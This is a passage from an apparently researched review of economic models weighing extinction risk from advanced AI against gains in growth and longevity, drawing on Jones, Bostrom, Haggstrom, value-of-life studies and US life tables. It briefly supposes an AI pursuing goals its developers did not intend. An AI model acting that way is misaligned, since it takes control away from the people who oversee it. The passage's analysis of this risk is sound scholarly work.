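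Discounting also affects whether each further halving of mortality justifies less risk than the last. If ρ − b is zero instead of 1%, every halving doubles the value of the future and justifies a 50% risk, however long people already live. Even then, the risk cutoff for faster growth falls from 3.5% to 2.2% when mortality halves.

### Whether the value of life outpaces income

The growth cutoffs fall only if the value of life rises faster than consumption. Economists measure this with the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL), the percentage by which VSL rises when income rises by 1%. With γ = 2, the model predicts an elasticity of slightly more than 2, so doubling consumption raises the dollar value of a year of life more than fourfold.

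Jones found the direct evidence "surprisingly difficult to come by", and the studies he cites have conflicting results. A meta-analysis by Viscusi and Aldy (2003) finds an income elasticity of the value of life below 1. Costa and Kahn (2004) and Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2000) instead track the value of life over time and find that it rises about twice as fast as income. The comparisons over time are closer to the question of how a society should change as it gets richer, but there are only two of them, and much besides income changes over several decades.

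If the elasticity of the value of a year of life with respect to consumption is exactly 1, a year of life is always worth six times consumption. In Jones's formula, this corresponds to a γ of about 0.83, and well-being has no ceiling. The risk cutoff for faster growth is then 80% today and stays there as consumption rises. Anyone who doubts on these grounds that rich societies should be more careful must also accept very large risks for wealth alone.

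Hall and Jones give cost figures that point towards the higher elasticity. They estimate that preventing one more death among Americans in their early forties cost $160,000 in 1950 and $1.9 million in 2000 (both in 2000 dollars). The cost rose about twelvefold while resources per person roughly tripled. If the country was spending about the right amount in both years, the value of life grew roughly twice as fast as income. That assumption is doubtful, because insurance encourages spending that patients wouldn't choose if they paid themselves.

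Research has also shifted toward health, as the theory predicts. Jones reports that health accounted for about 7% of US research spending in 1960 and about 25% in 2007. Across eight rich countries, the share rose from 9% in 1991 to 16% in 2006. He adds that researchers may simply be following health spending, which could be rising for other reasons.

Evidence from individuals is less favourable to the theory. Within the United States, health spending rises by much less than 1% when a person's income is 1% higher. Hall and Jones reply that insurance limits people's choices and may hide the effect. Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2009) used changes in oil prices to isolate changes in local incomes in the southern United States. They found that hospital spending rose by 0.7% for each 1% rise in income. Jones argues that such changes are temporary and local, so they may be weak evidence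 of what happens when a whole country becomes permanently richer. Both replies are reasonable, but the theory then relies on national trends, which have many possible causes.

The claim that people take fewer risks when they expect to live longer has less support. Hall and Jones derive it from their model, in which lower future mortality makes surviving this year worth more and so justifies spending more on it. They cite a similar argument by Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), that progress against one cause of death can make it worthwhile to spend more on preventing the others. Neither Hall and Jones nor Jones's growth paper tests whether people with longer life expectancies behave more cautiously.

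The expected effect also depends on how patient people are. In Jones's AI model, halving mortality makes the discounted future a third longer when ρ − b is 1%, but only 14% longer when it is 3%. Impatient people would hardly take less risk if medicine added a century to the end of their lives, because they put little weight on distant years.

### The argument for gambling once

The falling cutoffs suggest that a society could accept a large risk now, while its people are relatively poor and short-lived, and refuse such risks once AI has made them rich and healthy. This strategy is consistent with Jones's formula, but several of the formula's assumptions may make the initial risk look more worthwhile than it is.

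Jones's formula assumes that without AI, consumption keeps growing at 2% a year but mortality stays at 1% forever. If mortality instead kept falling by 1.2% a year, the American pace from 1960 to 2007, and AI halved it at every date, the cutoff for acceptable risk near the utility ceiling would drop from 25% to about 18%. If AI lowered mortality to 0.5% and then brought no further progress, ordinary medicine would catch up in 58 years and the cutoff would be only about 2%. The second case is probably too pessimistic about AI, but the comparison shows why the medical case for a gamble needs a forecast of medicine without advanced AI.

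Ordinary growth also lowers the risk a society should accept. At 2% a year, consumption doubles in 35 years, and the cutoff for a jump to 10% growth falls from 4.9% to 2.4%. A society might therefore accept a 4% risk today that its children would refuse. This is no reason to hurry, since the children would refuse the risk because they had already become rich without taking it. If wealth and lifespans are rising anyway, the same reasoning that supports caution after AI also supports caution before it.

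The strategy also assumes that the danger ends when the gamble succeeds. Because Jones's model treats a yearly extinction risk like ordinary mortality, a successful AI that left an extinction risk of half a percentage point a year would cancel the benefit of cutting mortality from 1% to 0.5%. The society might then want to be careful but be unable to, because the AI would already be in use.

A society that gambles and succeeds may still be tempted to gamble again. If it kept halving its mortality, each time accepting the highest risk the formula allows (25%, then 17%, then 10%, and so on), it would have only an even chance of surviving the whole series. Because each risk equals the cutoff, its expected welfare would be no higher at the end than at the start. To come out ahead, it would have to find gambles with risks well below the cutoff or turn most gambles down.

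The same preference for safety can also support an argument for speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) extends Jones's model to disasters that could end humanity. In this model, existential risk rises with total consumption and falls with society's safety efforts. At first people can build dangerous technology but aren't rich enough to spend much on protection. Later they spend more, and under some assumptions the risk rises and then falls. Faster growth can shorten the dangerous period, as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes in its summary of the model, and so improve humanity's long-run chances even if it increases the risk in the near term.

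This argument supports faster growth more clearly than it supports faster AI. Growth from other sources would make people richer, and more willing to pay for safety, before they faced the danger from AI. Faster AI development would bring that danger forward to a time when people were poorer. It could still shorten the dangerous period if early systems produced enough wealth, and enough of that wealth went into safety, before the most dangerous systems arrived.

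## Life-expectancy calculations for people alive today

Aschenbrenner's argument for speed concerns humanity's survival over the very long run. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom examines a more direct argument, which depends only on whether people already alive would live longer, on average, if someone launched a powerful AI. He does not define "superintelligence," but the word usually means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. His calculations take a person-affecting view, so they leave out everyone not yet born.

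### The basic formula

Let L₀ be the number of years people can expect to live without superintelligence, and L₁ the number they can expect if it arrives and goes well. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x)L₁ > L₀

The risk cutoff is therefore 1 − L₀/L₁.

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding the result. For L₁, he imagines medicine that keeps everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average, and the cutoff would be 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If the AI added only 20 years, making L₁ 60, the cutoff would be 33%.

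Life might also become better as well as longer. Bostrom gives each year a quality weight, q₀ before superintelligence and q₁ after it, and writes the condition in terms of mortality rates:

x < 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀)

Because life expectancy here is 1/m, this is the same comparison with each year multiplied by its quality. In the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, quality matters most when the gain in years is small. If L₁ is 60, doubling the quality of life raises the cutoff from 33% to 67%, and a tenfold improvement raises it to 93%. If L₁ is 1,400, the same improvements raise the cutoff from 97.1% to only 98.6% and 99.7%, respectively.

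With equal quality weights, this is Jones's mortality formula without discounting or births. Jones gets a cutoff of 25% because he assumes that mortality halves and discounts the future by 1% a year. Bostrom assumes that mortality falls by a factor of 35 and, in this first model, does not discount the future. Combining Bostrom's mortality rates with Jones's 1% discount rate gives a cutoff of 69%.

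### Discounting and the value of extra years

The 97% cutoff depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as a year of life now. Bostrom drops this assumption in his later models. With a discount rate ρ and a constant mortality rate m, a person's remaining life is worth 1/(m + ρ) years instead of 1/m. At a 3% discount rate, the 40 years without AI are worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2 years, and the 1,400 years with it are worth 32.6. The cutoff falls to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%.

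At this rate, whether people would live for 1,400 years or forever makes little difference to the cutoff. It would be 45% for an AI that abolished death and 36% for one that raised life expectancy to only 200 years.

People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He cites health economists who estimate that the value of a lifespan is proportional to its length raised to a power of about 0.65 to 0.85, and he uses 0.74. With that figure, doubling a lifespan makes it only 67% more valuable. Someone with 40 years left would accept an even chance of immediate death only if surviving meant living about 102 more years.

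Bostrom's formulas give these cutoffs for a person with 40 years left:

| How future years count | AI raises life expectancy to 1,400 years | AI raises it to 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | 97% | 33% |
| Diminishing value | 93% | 26% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 15% |
| Both | 35% | 11% |
| Both, with life twice as good after AI | 61% | 47% |

The discounted figures are probably too high, because the formula assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, whatever their age. Most real deaths come late in life, so people without AI would live through more of the near-term years, which discounting weights most heavily. If everyone had exactly 40 years left, the 44% cutoff would fall to 28%.

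Bostrom also models how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. He concludes that it is often best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Counting everyone who could ever live

Counting all future lives equally leads to a very different conclusion, as Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars, and that ten billion people could live around an average one. On those numbers, each second of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

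Galaxies last for billions of years, so delaying AI by a few decades would lose only a minute fraction of the life they could support, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years. A total utilitarian should therefore choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

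Jones's planner also counts future people but accepts a risk of 29%, partly because of discounting and partly because lower mortality in his model keeps adding people. In *Astronomical Waste*, the available stars limit how many people can live at once. Once a civilisation had reached that limit, longer lives would mean fewer births, so a total utilitarian would see little added value in them.

The 2003 article also discusses the person-affecting view. If none of the six billion people then alive could live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. Bostrom considered this a huge disaster, but one comparable to poverty and disease. He also thought it unwise to put the chance of a breakthrough in life extension below about 1%. Given such a chance, someone with a person-affecting view has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against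 the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The 2026 paper quantifies that comparison, so the two works differ mainly in whose lives they count.

Some supporters of faster AI argue that the total-utilitarian case for caution doesn't apply to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no intelligent life to settle the galaxies, but AI systems that killed everyone would still exist and could build a civilisation of their own. On this view, the loss would be the deaths of some eight billion people, which could be compared directly with the lives faster medical progress would save.

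This reply assumes that an AI civilisation would be valuable, which depends in particular on whether its members would be conscious. The total utilitarian's answer changes only if that assumption is nearly certain. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one, and a 10% chance that it would be worthless. Human extinction would then destroy a tenth as much expected value as it would if the AI civilisation were certain to be worthless, but avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk would still justify a delay of more than a million years.

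A better objection is that delay might not make the distant future any safer. People cannot reliably predict the effects of housing policy thirty years ahead, let alone those of an AI pause over millions of years. If a pause only postponed the risk without reducing it, more people would die during the delay with no gain in safety. *Astronomical Waste* shows how valuable a lasting reduction in risk would be, but not that slowing AI would achieve one.

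### What people want for their children and for humanity

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's calculation covers the well-being of existing people but leaves out most of what they want. Few people count all possible future lives equally, but many care about more than how long they themselves live. Parents may want their children to have children, and people with no descendants may still want humanity to continue.

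Bostrom considers family ties. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have many years ahead of them, while her grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for her sake. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. This answers only part of the objection, because it doesn't cover concern for people not yet born, which Haggstrom says he has.

Bostrom says in a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that any overall judgment about the best timing would have to consider other important factors. He has told critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view. He adds that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. They do, but a government can heavily favour the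 living and still care whether humanity goes extinct.

A small change to the formula shows how much this concern matters. Suppose each person values humanity's survival as much as K extra years of their own life. They keep this benefit if nobody launches the AI or if the launch succeeds, and lose it if everyone dies. The cutoff becomes

(L₁ − L₀)/(L₁ + K)

If people care about humanity's survival as much as about their own remaining 40 years, the 97% cutoff falls only to 94%. Under the same assumption, the cutoff falls from 33% to 20% with a gain of 20 years, and from 44% to 28% with a 1,400-year life expectancy and a 3% discount rate. Moderate concern for humanity therefore lowers the cutoff considerably unless people give full weight to years many centuries away.

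Bostrom's calculation also omits the possibility that a failed launch leaves people alive in conditions worse than death. If K measures how much worse than death those conditions are, in years of good life, the same formula again gives a lower cutoff.

Haggstrom expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. This is a guess, since he cites no survey, but his argument about consent doesn't depend on it. He argues that developers should get the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. The omission matters because Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery. A patient normally decides whether to have an operation, but a few companies or governments could launch an AI without asking the billions of people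 it might kill.

### A gamble that few survive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes in a footnote that the risk can also mean the expected share of the population that dies at launch. The formula therefore gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for a launch certain to kill 97% of people.

In a population of 8.3 billion, such a launch would kill about 8.05 billion people. The 249 million survivors would live 1,400 years each, for a total of about 349 billion years. Without the launch, all 8.3 billion people would live 40 years each, for a total of 332 billion years. Average life expectancy would therefore be slightly higher with the launch, despite the deaths.

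Most people would consider this bargain monstrous. Critics argue that the all-or-nothing gamble is even worse for anyone who cares about the future, because the bargain would leave 249 million survivors who could rebuild the population.

Bostrom replies that the simple formula shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when the risk would be acceptable. He also suggests that killing people chosen at random could be morally different from letting a technology develop, even if everyone's odds were the same. People who care about equality, he adds, may object to such unequal outcomes. The moral difference is plausible, but the calculation doesn't include it. His main models with discounting and diminishing value still average over good and bad outcomes, so the same comparison can be made at their lower cutoffs.

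The cutoff applies to the chance of extinction, which may be smaller than the chance that an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend, because, as Bostrom notes, such an AI would not necessarily kill everyone. On his assumptions, the tolerable chance of losing control could then be higher than 97%, if survivors still had reasonably good lives.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom's basic formula assumes that people have 40 years left unless someone launches superintelligence. DaystarEld, a pseudonymous commenter on the paper, argues that Bostrom should have estimated the chance that other advances in biotechnology will greatly extend lives over the next 20 to 40 years. Given that chance, a 30-year-old could refuse to gamble on superintelligence and still hope for a much longer life.

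Let p be the chance that other medical advances will give people the same 1,400-year life expectancy in time to benefit them. The cutoff is (1 − p) × 97%, which falls to 87% if p is 10% and to 49% if p is 50%.

Bostrom says that effective anti-ageing treatments could make it worthwhile to wait much longer before a launch, even if the treatments were still only expected. In his example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then lead to no more deaths among them than waiting less than ten years would at today's mortality.

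Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would lower mortality quickly, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach people around the world. This is a reason to assign a low probability to such a reduction, but it doesn't settle what the probability is over several decades. As DaystarEld points out, Bostrom varies the speed of safety research in detail but never estimates this probability. His main calculations in effect set it at zero. A realistic estimate would have to include medical progress from narrow scientific AI.

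### The old and the young face different gambles

An average of 40 years of remaining life combines people who have very different amounts of time left. Someone in their late seventies in a rich country has about 10 years left, and a child of about ten has about 70. The table gives the cutoff for each.

| Assumptions | 10 years left | 70 years left |
|---|---|---|
| AI raises life expectancy to 1,400 years | 99.3% | 95.0% |
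| AI adds 20 years | 67% | 22% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discount rate, constant mortality without AI | 76% | 31% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discount rate, death exactly on the expected date without AI | 73% | 10% |

In the first row, age makes little difference because 1,400 years is much longer than either person's remaining life. Under the other assumptions, the older person should accept far more risk. The bottom row is more realistic than the one above it for a child, who is very unlikely to die before old age. A child who discounts the future at 3% should therefore refuse an 11% risk, even for the chance to live for centuries.

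Age matters even more when waiting is possible. Suppose a ten-year delay would lower the risk from 20% to 5%. With a 1,400-year life expectancy and no discounting, an immediate launch gives both people 1,120 expected years. With the delay, Bostrom's constant-mortality model gives the child 1,162 years but the older person only 496, because the older person has a 63% chance of dying during the wait. So the child should prefer the delay and the older person an immediate launch.

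Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to the worst-off should launch sooner than would be best for the average person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose, and many cannot wait for better odds. He says people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. The argument assumes that the worst-off would receive the new treatments. Someone who gained neither years nor quality of life from a successful launch would have a cutoff of zero.

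Whether the old are worse off than the young is also debatable. The old have fewer years ahead, but they have already had decades that a child might lose. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived should weaken a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. If there is only one dose, he sees no reason to favour the 10-year-old just for having lived less time.

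Bostrom accepts that people who think life beyond about 70 adds little would favour a considerably later launch. For them, an early launch would put the young at risk of missing a full life and offer the old few extra years that they consider valuable, although a better quality of life could still be worth something. He rejects this view because he thinks those who hold it confuse old age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that often come with it.

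He cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues (1998) of hospital patients aged 80 or over. When researchers asked how much of one remaining year they would trade for excellent health, over two-thirds said they would give up a month or less. Patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less. This is good evidence that many very old people value another year of life highly, even when ill, but much weaker evidence of how they would value several more centuries.

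## What studies of risk and pay say a longer life is worth

In the study Bostrom cites, very old patients said how much time they would give up for better health. Most evidence on the value of longer lives comes instead from how people trade money against small risks of death.

### How wages put a price on risk

The most common method compares wages. Suppose two jobs need the same skills, but one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of a fatal accident each year. In an example from *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006), workers take the dangerous job only if it pays $500 a year more. Among 10,000 such workers, one more dies each year on average, and their combined extra pay of 10,000 × $500, or $5 million, is the value of a statistical life (VSL).

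Jobs differ in many ways besides danger, so economists compare large numbers of workers and try to separate the effect of risk on pay from the effects of education, experience and industry. The estimate will be wrong if economists miss an important factor or if workers don't know how dangerous their jobs are. People who choose dangerous work may also mind danger less than other people do.

What people spend on safety provides similar evidence. A driver who pays $300 for a feature that cuts the risk of dying by 1 in 30,000 values a statistical life at $9 million or more. Researchers also ask people in surveys what they would pay. Surveys can cover illness and old age, which wage data mostly miss, but respondents don't actually have to pay.

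The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bases its standard figure on 26 studies, 21 of wages and five of survey answers, according to its *Mortality Risk Valuation*. The figure therefore mostly describes working-age people facing accidents, while the medical case for AI is mostly about older people facing disease. The EPA also reports evidence that people pay more to avoid dying of cancer than to avoid other deaths, partly because cancer often involves a long illness, so wage studies may undervalue a cancer cure.

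### Official values and Jones's figure of six

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) values a statistical life at $14.1 million. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million around that figure, which reflects the spread of results in a review of earlier studies. The Department of Transportation's figure rose from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, table updated March 2026).

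EPA recommends a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts adjust for later years. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) puts the agency's recent value at about $11.7 million. EPA has stopped putting a money value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone until it has more confidence in its modelling, according to a statement quoted in *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*. The Fortune piece says that EPA has replaced its VSL with zero, which overstates the change. The research group Resources for the Future rejects the agency's reasons in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. The dispute is about EPA's use of VSL in air-pollution rules, and the other departments still use VSL.

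Jones's estimate of $250,000 for a year of life, about six times yearly consumption, assumes a VSL of $10 million and consumption of $40,000 per person. His 2025 paper puts American consumption at $56,000 per person, which would lower the multiple to 4.5 if VSL stayed at $10 million. With HHS's newer VSL of $14.1 million and 40.7 remaining years of life, a year is worth about $346,000, again about six times consumption.

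HHS gets a much higher value because it discounts future years. At 3% a year, 40.7 years of remaining life count as only 23.1, so each discounted year is worth $14.1 million ÷ 23.1, or $611,000, about eleven times consumption. Raising the multiple from 4.5 to 11 in Jones's main γ = 2 case lowers the cutoff for faster growth alone from 6.3% to 2.8%. With halved mortality as well, the cutoff falls only from 30% to 27%.

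### What medical progress has been worth

Murphy and Topel use VSL to value a century of medical progress. They start from an average VSL of $6.3 million for ages 25 to 55 and work out how much each year of life contributes to it. They count a year as worth a person's income, the value of their free time, and the enjoyment they get from spending and leisure beyond what these cost.

For a 50-year-old man who earns $60,000, counting free time at his hourly wage doubles his income to $120,000. Murphy and Topel put the extra enjoyment at 2.11 times that amount, so a year of his life is worth $120,000 × 3.11, or about $373,000. The 2.11 is the weakest part of the calculation, because it depends on how easily people can shift spending between years and on how poor they would have to be before life was no longer worth living. Other assumptions in their table give values from $169,000 to $731,000.

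American life expectancy rose by about 30 years during the twentieth century, and Murphy and Topel value the gain at more than $1.2 million for the average American alive in 2000. To check whether this is reasonable, they consider offering a 30-year-old man $1 million to accept the life expectancy of a 30-year-old in 1900, which was 11.3 years shorter, and estimate that he would find the choice close.

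The fall in mortality from 1970 to 2000 was worth $95 trillion to current and future Americans, in 2004 dollars. Subtracting the rise in health spending leaves $61 trillion. For women over 65, the extra spending exceeded the value of the added years, although the calculation leaves out improvements in quality of life. AI-driven medicine could have the same problem if it produced expensive treatments with small benefits.

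Murphy and Topel also estimate the value of future progress, this time without subtracting the cost of research or treatment. A permanent 1% cut in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to current and future Americans, and a cure would be worth about $50 trillion. Cutting deaths from every cause by 10% would be worth $18.5 trillion.

Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin argued that progress against one cause of death can raise the value of preventing others. Murphy and Topel estimate that the fall in mortality from 1970 to 2000 raised the value of further progress by 18%. A tool that advanced many fields of medicine together would therefore be worth more than the sum of what each advance would be worth on its own.

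### What slower ageing would be worth

Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, apply a similar model to ageing. They assume an average VSL of $11.5 million for Americans aged 25 to 65 and simulate how people would change their work, spending and leisure if they lived longer or stayed healthier. In one scenario, people live longer but their health declines at the usual rate. In another, ageing slows, so illness and death both come later.

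These are their values for successive extra years of life expectancy at age 40:

| Extra year | Longer life, usual decline in health | Slower ageing |
|---|---|---|
| First | $199,400 | $333,900 |
| Tenth | $149,100 | $286,300 |
| Twentieth | $105,900 | $236,100 |
| Thirtieth | $74,300 | $189,600 |

Each extra year of life is worth less than the one before because it comes later and, if life is extended without slowing ageing, is spent in worse health. When ageing slows, the value of each added year falls more gradually, and the thirtieth is worth nearly as much as the first year gained from life extension alone. Medical AI that only kept frail people alive would be much less valuable than AI that delayed frailty.

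For the United States as a whole, Scott and colleagues value a slowdown in aging that adds one year of life expectancy at $37.6 trillion, of which $29.7 trillion goes to people alive in 2017 and the rest to people born later. Adding ten years would be worth $366.8 trillion. These are one-time totals. At the study's 2% interest rate, the one-year gain is equivalent to about 3.5% of US GDP every year. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, a later study of a range of countries by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, puts the benefit of an extra year at about 4–5% of GDP annually.

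A review article, *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, reports a 270-fold difference between the 2021 estimate of $38 trillion and an earlier one of $7.1 trillion over 50 years. The review seems to have mistaken a total for a yearly benefit and counted the $38 trillion once for each of the 50 years. Scott and colleagues compare the estimates more carefully. The earlier study, by Goldman and colleagues (2013), valued a gain of 2.2 years. After matching its age group, discount rate and VSL, Scott and colleagues get $21 trillion, three times the earlier figure. They attribute the remaining difference to Goldman's assumption that ageing slows gradually instead of at once.

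The national totals are also hard to reconcile with the values per person. Multiplying the value of the first extra year at each age by the number of Americans of that age gives roughly $100 trillion for people alive in 2017, more than three times the published $29.7 trillion. Scott and colleagues do not explain the difference in their main text. Until someone does, the $38 trillion figure is better treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

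### The same prices applied to extinction

Placing a higher value on longer life also raises the value of avoiding a catastrophe. Jones values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person. Using the HHS range for VSL, that figure would be between $66,000 and $215,000. Using Scott and colleagues' VSL of $11.5 million, it would be $115,000. Their national total for an extra year of life expectancy works out at about $91,000 for each living American, so on their figures, an AI that slowed ageing enough to add one year would not be worth a 1% risk of killing everyone.

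If someone's remaining life is worth VSL, a gain worth G to them justifies a one-time risk of death of up to G/(VSL + G). The table applies this formula to the estimates above, using each study's VSL for everyone.

| Medical gain | Value per person | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% fewer deaths at every age (Murphy and Topel) | $66,000 | 1.0% |
| One year from slower ageing, national total (Scott and colleagues) | $91,000 | 0.8% |
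| One year from slower ageing, at age 40 (Scott and colleagues) | $334,000 | 2.8% |
| Ten years from slower ageing, national total (Scott and colleagues) | $898,000 | 7% |
| Ten years from slower ageing, at age 40 (Scott and colleagues) | $3.1 million | 21% |

The first row is the most useful check on Jones's model, in which a 10% cut in mortality justifies a 5% risk. Murphy and Topel's figure justifies a risk of only about 1%, even though it includes gains to people not yet born. They use real death rates, which are highest in old age, so most of the benefit comes decades later. They also discount that benefit at 3.5% a year. Jones assumes that people face the same risk of death at every age, so his medical gains begin at once.

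The last two rows describe the same medical advance, but their cutoffs differ by a factor of three because of the unexplained gap between the national totals and the values per person. Even the larger cutoff, which requires a decade of extra life with better health, is below Jones's 29%.

### From one in ten thousand to one in four

Workers in VSL studies typically face a risk of death of around 1 in 10,000 a year. EPA says its rules usually reduce yearly risks by no more than 1 in 1,000. Jones's mortality cutoffs involve a one-time risk of 25% or more, at least 250 times EPA's upper figure.

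Multiplying the value of a statistical life (VSL) by a large risk gives impossible answers. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 25% risk of death would be worth $2.5 million per person, far more than most people could ever pay. Under Jones's utility function with γ = 2, people whose consumption would otherwise stay constant would permanently give up about 6% of it to avoid a 1% risk of immediate death, and 60% to avoid a 25% risk. Scaling up the 6% in proportion to the risk would instead give 150%.

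The difference is larger when someone has to be paid to accept the risk. About 6% more consumption for life compensates for a 1% risk of death, but no amount of money compensates for a risk above 14%. The high mortality cutoffs apply when people receive extra years instead of money. They rest on the assumption that people would trade a large chance of dying now for extra years at the same rate as a tiny one, which wage studies don't test.

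The Covid-19 pandemic offers a rough test with a somewhat larger risk. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) used standard values of life to calculate that Americans would pay 28% of GDP to avoid a disease with a 0.44% death rate. Jones (2025) estimates that Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The gap shows how much behaviour in an emergency can differ from what the standard values predict. It doesn't show that VSL is seven times too high, because the lost activity prevented only some of the deaths, and Jones doubts that 4% was the best amount.

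### Years far in the future

HHS's discount rates limit the value of a very long life, as discounting does in Bostrom's calculations. At 3%, an endless life counts as about 34 years and the remaining life of a 40-year-old today counts as 23.1, so even an AI that abolished death would justify a risk of only about 32%. At 7%, the other rate HHS uses, the figures are about 15 and 13.7 years, and the highest justifiable risk is about 7%.

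These rates are meant for regulations, which rarely affect anyone for more than a few decades. Workers have never had to choose between higher pay and an extra year of life centuries from now, so VSL studies provide almost no evidence about how people would value such a year. Placing a high value on centuries of extra life therefore requires an ethical argument for counting distant years almost fully.

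### Old and young, rich and poor

EPA applies the same VSL whatever a person's age or income. Murphy and Topel estimate that the value of a person's remaining life falls from about $7 million near age 30 to $5 million at 50 and $2 million at 70. HHS's *Updating Value per Statistical Life Estimates* (2021) recommends that analysts also test a constant value for each year of life in good health when a rule mainly affects the very young or very old.

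Using a single value for every death makes the medical case for fast AI look stronger than using a value based on remaining years, because medicine mostly prevents deaths among older people, while an extinction event would kill people of every age. If every death counts equally, saving one 70-year-old offsets the loss of one 30-year-old. On Murphy and Topel's values, we would have to save three or four 70-year-olds to offset that loss.

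In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) set the value of a life under 18 at twice the adult figure, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The commission withdrew that guidance in February 2026, citing weaknesses in the evidence and a mismatch with other agencies (CPSC 2026).

American VSL estimates are even harder to apply worldwide, because VSL rises with income. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, a year of life is worth nothing to someone who consumes a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly want to keep living, so the formula can't describe them.

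Measuring what people can pay also gives the rich more influence over the result. Suppose an AI would lengthen lives only in rich countries but put everyone in the world at risk. In dollars, the gains to the rich could exceed the losses to a much larger number of poor people. Comparing years of life gained with years lost avoids this problem, provided the analyst accounts for who receives the extra years.

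### Whether people want much longer lives

In the models, every extra year has some value, but many people say they don't want a very long life. For its 2013 report *Living to 120 and Beyond*, the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. Of those surveyed, 56% said no and 38% said yes, although about two-thirds thought most other people would want the treatments. The respondents' median ideal lifespan was 90.

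Someone who wants to live only to 90 could still gain substantially from medical progress. A 40-year-old American has 40.7 years left on average, so reaching 90 would add a little over nine. Without discounting, someone who wanted those years and placed no value on later ones would accept a risk of death of up to about 19% to gain them, and the prospect of living for centuries would not raise that figure.

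Some people may say no because they confuse old age with illness. Bostrom suspects this of those who see little value in life beyond 70. Murphy and Topel quote EPA's Science Advisory Board, which said in 2000 that no published study had found chronically ill people willing to pay less than others for a longer life. Like the hospital patients' answers, this suggests that people in poor health often value extra years more than healthy people expect.

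## What life tables say about how far lives could lengthen

Halving the death rate would double life expectancy only if the risk of death were the same at every age, as it is in Jones's model. Life tables let researchers calculate how many years the same cut would add at real death rates.

### How a life table works

A life table follows 100,000 imaginary people from birth until the last of them dies. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) uses the American death rates of 2024 for each year of age. In this table, 553 people die before their first birthday and another 40 before their second, while 58,997 reach age 80 and 2,116 reach 100. All 100,000 together live 7,897,103 years, which gives a life expectancy at birth of 79.0 years.

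Demographers call this a period life table because it describes the death rates of a single period. Babies born in 2024 will live longer than 79 years on average if death rates keep falling, so the table is not a forecast of their lifespans. But it is well suited to testing Jones's assumption, because anyone can change the death rates and recalculate life expectancy.

### Death rates double about every eight years

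These are the yearly risks of death in the 2024 table at eight-year intervals:

| Age | Chance of dying within a year |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39% |
| 58 | 0.73% |
| 66 | 1.38% |
| 74 | 2.51% |
| 82 | 5.76% |
| 90 | 13.80% |

Between 50 and 90 the risk doubles every 7.8 years on average, a little more slowly at the start of that range and faster at the end. Demographers call this the Gompertz pattern, after the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz, who described it in 1825. In symbols, with m(x) as the mortality rate at age x,

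m(x + 8) ≈ 2 × m(x)

Halving everyone's death rate would give each adult roughly the risk of someone eight years younger. A 66-year-old's risk would fall from 1.38% to 0.69%, about the same as a 57-year-old's today. Eight years later, that person's risk would be back near 1.38%.

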